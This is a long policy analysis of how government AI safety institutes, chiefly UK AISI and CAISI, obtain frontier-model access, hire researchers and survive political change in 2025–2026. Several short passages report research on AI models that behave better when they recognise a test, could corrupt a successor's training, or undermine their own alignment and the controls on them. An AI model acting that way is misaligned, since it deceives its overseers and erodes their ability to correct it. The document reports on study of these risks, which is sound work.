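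Companies may influence which questions alignment researchers study more than what answers they reach. UK AISI wants companies to use its work, so its managers have a reason to favour projects that fit the way companies already train models. They might be less enthusiastic about a project meant to show that this whole approach is unsafe. This kind of capture would be hard to detect, because studies that nobody starts leave no results to compare. The institute's interest in debate theory is evidence against such capture so far, since companies have shown little demand for that work.

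### Why complete separation would also be costly

An institute could avoid all these conflicts by refusing AI companies' money, models and former staff, but it would know much less. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, and a researcher at Google DeepMind led the work on prover-estimator debate. UK AISI discovered what Mythos 5 would do because it had access to the model with some of its safety filters off. Pierce's warning about "sterile" research institutes applies here, since an institute with no contact with the companies could spend years on a problem they had already solved or a type of model they no longer used.

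This is a strong case for hiring people from companies and keeping access to their models, but a weaker one for taking their money, because a cash donation brings no technical knowledge. A public institute could accept the staff and the access, publish its conflict-of-interest rules, and pay for its own research. For the Alignment Project, replacing OpenAI's contribution would take less than 5 per cent of the £120 million that the Treasury announced for UK AISI in October. Replacing the donations to the biosecurity lab would cost more, but the government could provide cash for model access and let the researchers choose the supplier.

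## Access to the most capable models

The Treasury could replace OpenAI's funding for the Alignment Project if it ended, but it could do little if OpenAI stopped sharing its models early, because OpenAI decides who may use them. How much a public institute would lose without early access depends on what its researchers want to do with a model.

### Levels of access

Suppose a researcher wants to build a detector that catches an AI model when it lies. She could start with the public interface, the chat window or API that customers use. There she can ask the model thousands of questions to which she knows the answers, or have two copies of it debate each other. But she sees only what the model writes, so she can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake. She also has to use the model with the company's filters on, and the company may replace it halfway through her study.

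Companies give some testers a model before its release, or a version with fewer restrictions. A researcher studying a model that lies could use an early version to check whether the lying began before the last stages of training. With the filters off, she could ask about subjects that the public version refuses to discuss, such as how to attack a computer network. She still could not change the model, so she could not test a way to stop it from lying.

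A researcher with permission to retrain, or fine-tune, the model could reward it for winning debates and see whether it became more honest, or train it to lie about certain facts and see whether a lie detector caught it. Irving and his co-authors had to train their own models to test lie detectors properly. But companies that offer fine-tuning usually run it on their own computers and limit customers to a few standard methods, so a researcher may not be able to try a new training method.

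The deepest access is to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its internal activity (the values it computes while working on an answer). With this access, a researcher could look for a pattern that appears when the model lies, build a lie detector from it, and suppress the pattern to see whether the lies stop. To find out how the model learned to lie, she would also need the training data and copies of the model saved earlier in training, which companies often keep private even when they publish the weights.

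Companies have good reasons to guard their weights. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Irving told the Guardian the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An institute with its own copy would be one more place to steal from. Public researchers who want this level of access to a frontier model will probably have to work on machines that the company controls.

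### Research that needs no frontier model

Much of UK AISI's alignment agenda does not require access to frontier models. The validity of a proof about a training method does not depend on which models exist, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not need a frontier model to prove their theorems about debate. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a small image classifier. Psychologists who study the mistakes of human judges need volunteers and a competent chatbot, but a year-old model could be enough.

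The institute's safety case for honesty suggests which research needs the most capable models. Experiments can partly answer whether training finds the honest strategy, and researchers can sensibly start with small models, which they can train from scratch. Small models are harder to use for studying whether a system stays honest in unfamiliar situations, because a more capable model may understand its situation differently, for instance by recognising a test. Debate experiments may also need stronger models than today's.

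A programme that begins with theory can therefore go years without access to the most capable models. It will eventually need that access, because a company will want evidence from large models before it changes how it trains its own.

### What the government institutes get

UK AISI receives some models before release, sometimes with safety filters switched off. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it had worked with the British and American institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

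A memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is closer to what a research laboratory would want. Under it, the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI, and the two publish joint research. One topic is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a problem that will outlast any single product. But neither side can normally enforce such a memorandum in court.

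All of this is voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing it would take legislation.

CAISI's access is formally voluntary too. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. But the US government can put pressure on American companies in other ways. In June 2026, it temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards.

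*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. British ministers have much less influence over American companies.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

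Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model has relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, which did not include UK AISI. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other US and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office did not complain publicly and, as Jones reports, said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others in the industry. That same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

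On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and both companies declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

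A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of more capable models at the time, after a series of incidents.

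This reasoning makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since each new group of users adds to the risk until someone fixes the flaws. It makes less sense once the public can use the model, although a version without safety filters would still be more dangerous than the public one. It also treats a close ally's safety testers as a risk, even though they might have found problems that the American reviewers missed.

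On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Butcher, citing that report, says the decision followed lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters saw a softer American stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House did not immediately comment, so its reasons are unclear.

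It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic launched it more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, so this explanation holds only if the request, or the policy behind it, came well before the news reports. If the policy covered every frontier model, UK AISI's test of Astra in early September is hard to explain, unless American officials had already finished their own review of Astra.

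The US government was the obstacle, at least for the later models. A British law requiring companies to share their models might not have helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had contradictory instructions from two governments. They would probably have followed the US government, which had power over their exports.

### What a 17-day gap costs

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the news of the request and the news of its reversal. The news of the reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

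This loss of access was serious for a tester, because the main value of pre-deployment testing is that a company can fix a problem before the public encounters it. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least five models between 1 and 22 September, and UK AISI appears to have had early access to only one of them, Astra. It regained access in October, too late to test the others before release. The institute could still examine those models and warn people about any flaws it found, but only after the public had started using them.

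Seventeen days is less than half of 1 per cent of a ten-year research programme. Theorists would hardly notice. An experimenter who depended on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI could spend the time analysing old results or working with another model.

The uncertainty would probably do more harm than the delay. Suppose a researcher is considering a project that will fail without deep access to a frontier model in its third year. In August 2026 she might have put the chance of losing that access at 5 per cent. By October she might reasonably have put it at 20 per cent and chosen a less ambitious project.

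Over ten years, companies' ordinary commercial decisions to retire old models when newer ones replace them may matter even more. A scientist in 2032 can't repeat an experiment on a model withdrawn in 2028. A long programme might gain more from a promise to keep certain old models available than from early access to each new one. Testers have little reason to ask for such a promise, so an institute that negotiates mainly on their behalf may never get it.

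### Evaluators inside the companies

During the same autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do harm during that period, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's practices, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model. In addition, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

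Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This was much more access than METR had in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

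Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove confidential details.

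Those redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

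METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without private data would have struggled to make that criticism.

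OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training gives models a reason to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, whether models do this during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

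The assessors at OpenAI publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo's staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They could say, for instance, that they were unable to examine a particular stage of training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but he approves of the assessors, considers their investigations valuable and hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller.

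Neither company has created a home for long-term research. Four months is enough to assess a training process but not to develop a better one. The limits on publication would also hurt a scientist more than an evaluator. If METR says that it has seen the evidence and that a risk is low, readers who trust METR have learned something. But if a scientist finds a new way to detect lies and the company removes the details from the publication, nobody else can check, improve or use the method.

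Even so, these arrangements weaken one argument for public institutes, that governments can get closer to frontier models than other outsiders can. Apollo Research, a private non-profit, will study how real training affects a model's tendency to undermine its controls. This is an alignment question that a tester who receives a nearly finished model cannot answer. Apollo got the access it needs for this work by agreement, without any special powers.

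Companies may also spend more on this work than governments do. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. That is at least $200 million a year each, compared with about $80 million a year in UK AISI's four-year plan. Anthropic admits that embedded evaluators have no settled source of funding and no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. CAISI's job includes standards, so it could help write these. UK AISI could ask to place its own staff inside companies, with longer stays and firmer rights to publish methods.

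### The SAFE AI Act

A law could also place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. The Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

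Evaluators with a right of access would not have to stay on good terms with a company to keep it, but they might learn less from its staff. An engineer may tell a visiting researcher over lunch about an experiment that went wrong, but say nothing to an official whose agency can block the next release. Much of what Bell's researchers learned about the telephone network came from this kind of informal contact.

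A right to evaluate a model also does not include a right to do research on it. A scientist who wanted to retrain a frontier model using debate would need computing time, the company's help, and permission to publish the results. Congress could write those into a later version, but companies would have better reason to resist a duty to support open-ended research than a duty to accept inspectors, and would resist it more strongly.

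The draft is far from becoming law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. UK AISI would gain nothing directly. A stronger American regulator might share its findings with British colleagues, or it might insist even more firmly on going first.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

Researchers can already retrain open-weight models and study their internals. Anyone can download the weights and keep them permanently. OpenAI describes this as a danger of its own open models, since determined attackers could remove the safeguards and the company could not revoke their access. It is an advantage for a ten-year research programme, because a request from the White House cannot interrupt the work and another laboratory can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model in 2036.

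The usual objection to experimenting on open models is that they are less capable. UK AISI estimates that the leading open models reach a given level of ability on cyber tasks 4 to 7 months after the leading closed models first do. By this estimate, the best open model in December 2026 has roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had between May and August.

A seven-month lag between open and closed models is far too long for a tester who has to examine a model before its release next week, but it is only about 6 per cent of a ten-year research programme. Most of what a researcher learns about lie detectors from an open model will probably still apply to the latest closed one. She can test this by repeating the experiment on each new open model. If the detector works equally well on three generations, she has some reason to expect it to work on a closed model half a year ahead.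 If it gets worse each time, she has learned something important without frontier access.

However, the estimate covers hacking ability, and alignment researchers care more about what a model is inclined to do. Two models can be equally able to break into a computer but differ in whether they would do it without permission. These tendencies depend on how each developer trained its model. XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the institute's tests. An open model with the same hacking skill might never behave that way, or might misbehave differently, and studying it would not explain what went wrong in Anthropic's training.

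The lag in hacking may also differ from the lag in other abilities. An open model could match a closed one at finding software flaws but be much worse at sustaining a long argument, which matters more for debate. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so open models are further behind the best existing systems than behind the best released ones. If a dangerous tendency appears suddenly above some level of ability, a researcher with open models will encounter it months after the companies do, and that delay could matter a great deal when progress is fast.

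Research on open models can't settle some questions, such as why Anthropic's newer models behaved better, which UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about. A researcher with access to those models' internal activity could look for a pattern that appears when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the good behaviour survives. She could develop the technique on open models, but she would then have to use it on Anthropic's.

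A long-term programme could plan around this. Its theorists would need no models, and its experimenters could do most of their work on open models, using the public supercomputers that UK AISI can already use. They would need deep access to a closed model only to confirm their most promising results, perhaps for a few months every year or two. An institute could negotiate that access well in advance, and a delay of 17 days would do the research little harm.

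## Hiring and keeping researchers under civil-service rules

A programme that needs deep access to a closed model for a few months every year or two also needs researchers who stay long enough to use it. People who doubt that a government can manage this usually blame civil-service hiring, which involves four constraints: recruitment time, pay, length of appointment, and eligibility based on nationality and security checks. Easing one constraint can make another worse. For example, UK AISI has been able to hire quickly partly because many of its recruits accept two-year appointments.

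### The merit rule and its exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to select staff "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* explains these three requirements. Merit means the job goes to the best available person, judged against published criteria. A fair process assesses every candidate impartially and consistently. In an open competition, the department advertises the job publicly and anyone may apply. An appointment that fails any of these requirements is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

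Mervin Kelly could offer a job at Bell Labs to a brilliant complexity theorist he had met at a conference. A British official who wants to hire her has to write selection criteria, set the pay, advertise the job, and set up a panel of at least two people to rank the applicants. If she comes second, she gets an offer only if the winner turns the job down. If she wants more than 20 per cent above the advertised salary, the department has to ask the Civil Service Commission, which considers whether the higher figure would have attracted better applicants. These rules can be maddening for a research director who has found the right person, but they are meant to stop officials from making the same claim to hire their friends.

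Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions justified by the needs of the civil service. The Commission's *Exceptions*, updated in August 2026, lists ten types, two of which fit AI researchers. Exception 1 is for temporary jobs that are too urgent or too short for a full competition. Exception 4 is for highly specialist skills. Both allow appointments of up to two years.

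Departments need the Civil Service Commission's prior approval to use these exceptions for salaries above £97,000, according to the Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. UK AISI's senior researchers earn more than that, so using an exception to hire each of them would normally require a separate business case.

### Class approvals

The institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The two bodies worked out a pilot scheme of "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees to a set number of exceptional appointments of a certain type before the department has found the people. The department must meet conditions, which for UK AISI include technical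 and behavioural interviews, and it reports each appointment afterwards.

The Commission began with a small number of posts and allowed more as it gained confidence from the institute's reports. It has since used the same approach with other organisations. This account comes from the regulator and quotes one of the institute's leaders, and both have reason to present the scheme as a success. But the public record confirms that UK AISI has used the scheme heavily.

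The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 appointments at the institute, each for 24 months, that the department reported between April and October 2025. They include the Head of Alignment (Benjamin Hilton), the Head of Testing, a senior research scientist, the chief information security officer and seven engineers or engineering managers. The list excludes appointments below Pay Band 2, so the institute probably made more appointments by exception.

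All 15 also came under Exception 1, for temporary needs, and none under the exception for specialist skills. Urgency is enough to justify an appointment under Exception 1, and alignment research can be urgent even if it takes a long time. But it is awkward for a department to tell the Treasury that a research programme needs a decade while telling the Commission that its leader's job is too urgent or too short for a competition. Urgency will also be harder to argue at each renewal, because the department will by then have had two years to hold a competition.

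Exceptions also attract suspicion. After public interest in several civil-service appointments in the summer of 2024, the Civil Service Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. Its annual report for 2024–25 says that departments had made fewer than usual and that the Commission was largely satisfied, although some appointments lacked a good reason for their length. The Commission told departments to plan for each temporary appointee's succession. A research group that relies on exceptions could therefore find them harder to get after a scandal in another department.

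### Nationality and security clearance

The UK AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page in November 2026. Its non-technical staff must meet the standard civil-service rules, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having indefinite leave to remain in Britain.

That flexibility does not seem to extend to every technical job. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI*, was for a fair and open competition, which avoids the two-year limit on appointments by exception. But it applied the standard nationality rules and ruled out visa sponsorship, which excluded many foreigners. An American mathematician with no other right to work in Britain could not have taken the job, although she might have been appointed by exception for two years.

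Security checks are another obstacle. All staff need a criminal record check and basic clearance. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, from August 2026, also states a "strong preference" for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level up usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to London to work on debate may therefore become eligible for the counter-terrorist check at about the time her appointment ends.

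Not every job needs vetting, and the institute states higher requirements only for particular posts. A debate theorist who never sees secret material could work without vetting, but she might be unable to join the testers' more sensitive discussions. Part of the case for employing her in government was that she would hear what the testers had found.

### Pay

Most of UK AISI's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a fairly ordinary civil-service base with a "technical allowance", which makes up almost half of the total at the top level. UK AISI said in a 2026 advertisement for its Model Transparency team that it expected to appoint researchers at Level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), or at Level 5 if they were exceptional.

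Companies pay far more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listing offers £250,000 to £270,000, roughly three times UK AISI's Level 4 pay in the same city, before any shares in the company. The government's pension is generous, but UK AISI pays its 28.97 per cent contribution only on base salary, so the contribution is worth about £13,700 a year at Level 4.

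Non-profits can now also outbid the institute. Resolution says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though it does not try to match the shares that AI companies offer. On Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, it offers operations staff in Berkeley $198,000 (about £148,000). That is slightly more than UK AISI's top pay level for scientists and engineers, although Berkeley is expensive to live in.

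UK AISI appears to pay well compared with British research institutions. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term post in its defence and security programme at less than £60,000.

| Post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, defence and security | £54,612–£58,482 |
| UK AISI, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
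| UK AISI, Level 7 (highest) | £145,000 |
| Resolution, operations staff | about £148,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment research, London | £250,000–£270,000 |

The pay gap with the companies has probably widened. The AI Safety Institute advertised jobs at Levels 4 and 5 for £85,000 to £115,000 in 2024, and those levels paid the same in August 2026. The base salary rose during 2026, but the allowance fell by the same amount, so staff gained a little in pension while their total pay stayed flat and prices rose.

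The institute could afford to pay a few people much more. Raising ten researchers from £95,000 to £250,000 would cost about £1.6 million a year in salaries, less than 3 per cent of its planned budget. Justifying those salaries against what others in government earn would be harder. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, reports that the department offered up to £174,000 for a director general who would lead 500 staff and oversee UK AISI, among other things. A minister would have to explain why a mathematician two or three levels below the director general should earn £76,000 more.

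### Hiring in the US

The US has the same four constraints in a different form. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay table of 15 grades with ten steps each. NIST, which houses CAISI, uses broader pay bands that give managers more freedom over starting salaries, but these are also capped. The General Schedule cap was $195,200 in 2025, or about £145,000, which is also UK AISI's top rate.

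This ceiling matters more than it would in London because American companies pay so much. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal cap in total compensation. Senior researchers receive at least five times the cap, or nearly $1 million a year. Many also own shares in AI companies, which can prevent them from working on anything that affects those companies' value.

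Direct-hire authority lets an agency hire faster by skipping the usual ranking of candidates when it faces a severe shortage or a critical need, although it must still announce the job publicly. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, gave agencies this authority for several types of AI job. Offers made under it are still subject to the pay cap.

Temporary exchanges can avoid the cap. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow a professor for up to two years and extend the loan for up to two more. She can stay on her university's payroll and keep her tenure while the agency reimburses the university. This may suit a theorist better than UK AISI's standard appointment, since she has a permanent job to return to. But AI companies cannot lend staff under the Act, and four years is shorter than many research programmes.

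Ordinary federal civil-service jobs are generally open only to US citizens and nationals. NIST hosts foreign scientists as guest researchers, but a guest is in a weak position to lead a ten-year programme.

New US federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, during which they have very limited rights to appeal a dismissal. In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss probationary staff in large numbers. Press reports that month said that NIST might lose about 500 people, including many at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST dismissed only several dozen in early March, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI.

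The institute was especially exposed because it had opened only about a year earlier, and most of the people it had recruited from outside government were still on probation. Even those who kept their jobs had spent weeks wondering whether to look for new ones. One such month would be enough to make a researcher with a standing offer from a company reconsider staying, and future candidates will have read about what happened.

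The Federation of American Scientists wants a new contractor-run laboratory largely because such laboratories can hire outside civil-service rules. It argues that expanding CAISI would keep the same limits on pay and speed.

### Whether the rules keep good people out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government institute can hire some of the best researchers, despite the common complaint that they have faster and richer offers elsewhere. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, from June 2026, puts its technical staff at more than 100. Irving left DeepMind to join it. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls it his favourite job to date and writes that friction with the rest of government has fallen in many ways, because people give more freedom to a team that has produced results.

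The institute achieved this success under exceptions to the ordinary rules. The Commission let it hire without full competitions, and the department let it add up to £70,000 to a base salary of about £75,000. An institute without either exception might have recruited far fewer people. CAISI, which has a smaller budget and less freedom, is probably closer to that position.

Having a hundred technical staff is also weak evidence that an institute can hire the people it needs for alignment theory. An institute can test models well with many good engineers, but progress on debate as an alignment method has depended on a handful of people, most of whom worked elsewhere. Judging whether hiring rules hold back the theory requires knowing how many of the 20 or 30 strongest candidates in the world turned the institute down, and why. Hiring records would not include those who never applied.

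Low pay may even select for useful qualities, since someone who accepts a third of what Anthropic offers probably cares about the work, or about doing it in public service. The Federation of American Scientists observes that many senior industry researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower salaries, because they want freedom to choose problems and publish. UK AISI offers some of this freedom too, and advertises "research bets without product pressure". But unlike a tenured professor, a researcher on a 24-month appointment has that freedom only until she needs to look for her next job.

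### Two-year appointments and six-year problems

Two-year appointments suit testing. New models arrive every few months, so a tester can finish dozens of useful projects before leaving. Someone who worked at an AI company last year also knows things a permanent official does not.

Suppose ten researchers on two-year appointments start on a problem that takes six years to solve. Each needs two renewals to stay until the end. If 70 per cent stay at each renewal, about five of the ten will remain (0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent). If the solution depends on two particular people and each decides independently, the chance that both remain is about one in four.

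The result depends heavily on the renewal rate. At 85 per cent, about seven of the original ten researchers would stay to the end, but at 50 per cent only two or three would. Nobody has published the actual rate, so both are plausible.

The institute would replace people as they left, so losing half the team would be less damaging than it sounds. If newcomers stay at the same rate as the original members, the team at the end of year six would have about five members with six years on the problem, two with four years and three with two years, an average of 4.4 years. Enough people would remember why the team had abandoned an approach in year one, unless everyone who knew the reason was among the five who had left.

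Permanent staff also leave. A laboratory that lost one person in ten every year would keep 53 per cent of its original team after six years, hardly more than in the example. Fixed terms do serious damage only if they drive away people who would otherwise have stayed. An American on a sponsored visa has more reason to go early than a British colleague with a house in London, because the American may have to leave the country when the job ends.

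The history of debate suggests that work on a long-term problem can continue when researchers change employers. The corrected theorem of July 2026 came eight years, or four two-year appointments, after the 2018 proposal. In that time Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to UK AISI, then to Resolution, and he continued the work with co-authors at other institutions. A mathematician can take an unfinished proof to a new job, but an experimenter may have to leave behind a training system that took three years to build.

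Fixed terms may do more harm by pushing researchers toward safe problems than by causing institutes to lose them. A researcher on a 24-month appointment will probably start looking for her next job after about 18 months. If she spends those 18 months on a hard question and gets nowhere, she has nothing to show an employer. A safer project, such as comparing ten lie detectors on current models, will almost certainly produce a paper. She might choose the safer project even if her manager intended to renew her appointment, because the manager cannot promise that the Commission will agree. At Bell Labs, someone whose project failed could usually expect to start another one there.

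In practice, the Civil Service Commission rarely refuses requests to extend exceptional appointments. It reports that in 2024–25 it refused four of 233 requests to keep appointees below the senior pay band beyond two years or beyond the term it had already agreed. It refused two of 49 requests to extend more senior appointments, though most of the 49 concerned people on secondment from other employers. These figures cover the whole civil service, and departments presumably do not submit hopeless cases. A good researcher whose department wants to keep her will probably be able to stay.

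Making a scientist on a temporary appointment permanent is harder. The Recruitment Principles let departments convert temporary appointments into permanent ones only at junior grades, so she would have to win an open competition to stay permanently. She also could not easily leave and come back. The rules let former civil servants return within five years without a new competition, but only if they were originally hired through one.

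The Commission can approve longer terms, and did so under the AUKUS submarine agreement. It issued a class approval for Australians to work in Britain's nuclear defence programme for up to five years, so that they could learn skills that take a long time to acquire. The department could make much the same case for alignment theorists. With five-year appointments, research that takes six years would need one renewal instead of two, and a researcher could spend three years on a question before worrying about her next job.

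An institute could also reasonably keep two-year terms and treat them as training. Resolution's founders plan to hire experienced people and worry that the field has too few jobs, such as postdoctoral posts, for younger researchers. UK AISI could fill that gap. Irving recommends it to people early in their careers, partly for the mentoring. The institute would then train alignment researchers for other organisations, which is valuable, but it would give up on finishing the slowest problems itself.

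### Departures so far

UK AISI does not publish how many staff leave or how many appointments it extends. It has reported more than 100 technical staff for some time, so it has at least replaced the people it lost. The clearest known loss came in 2026, when Irving and several alignment researchers left for Resolution. They made up a large share of a team of perhaps ten people.

Nothing public shows that the hiring rules caused those departures. Irving stayed a little over two years, close to the length of a standard exceptional appointment, but he cites family reasons for returning to California and still advises the institute. The others could have left for the money, to join the larger theory group, or because their terms were ending.

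Most of the 12- to 24-month terms that began in 2024 have now ended, and the Commission's figures do not show how many people stayed. The 15 appointments from 2025 will be easier to follow because the Commission has published names and term lengths. If Hilton's 24-month term began when the department reported his appointment, it will end in April 2027, and the institute will need the Commission's approval to keep him on the same basis.

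## Changes of government, remit and leadership

The request to keep Hilton beyond April 2027 will come from a different department than the one that hired him, and under a different prime minister. CAISI has changed more. In 2026 it had at least three heads and a new name, and it largely stopped publishing its evaluations.

Political volatility is the risk that politics will change a public body before its researchers finish their work. A government can close the body, rename it, give it a different job, replace its leaders, restrict what it publishes, or change who it reports to. A ten-year programme that starts in January 2027 will run through at least two British general elections and three American presidential elections, so its staff should expect several of these changes, some of which would harm the research much more than others.

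### CAISI under two presidents

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. Congress gave it some money but passed no law to establish it, so a later president could change it without asking Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. By March, according to press reports, NIST had removed mentions of AI safety from its agreement with outside research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

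In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. It would still run voluntary tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that the Commerce Department thought too burdensome for American companies. The new mission included nothing as broad as the first goal of the institute's 2024 strategy, which was to advance the science of AI safety.

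The published work moved in the same direction. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After the American institute was renamed CAISI, its best-known reports were about Chinese models.

Collin Burns became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from mid-2026, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Burns is known for research on extracting knowledge from language models whose answers may be false, and on whether weak supervisors can train stronger models. Both are alignment problems close to the ones UK AISI studies.

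His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November.

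### The halt in publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources, cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under the order, which Trump had signed on 2 June, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-security agency were to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

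Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the order's security aims but argued that open findings help other researchers and test designers. For example, he said, CAISI's report on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses away from them.

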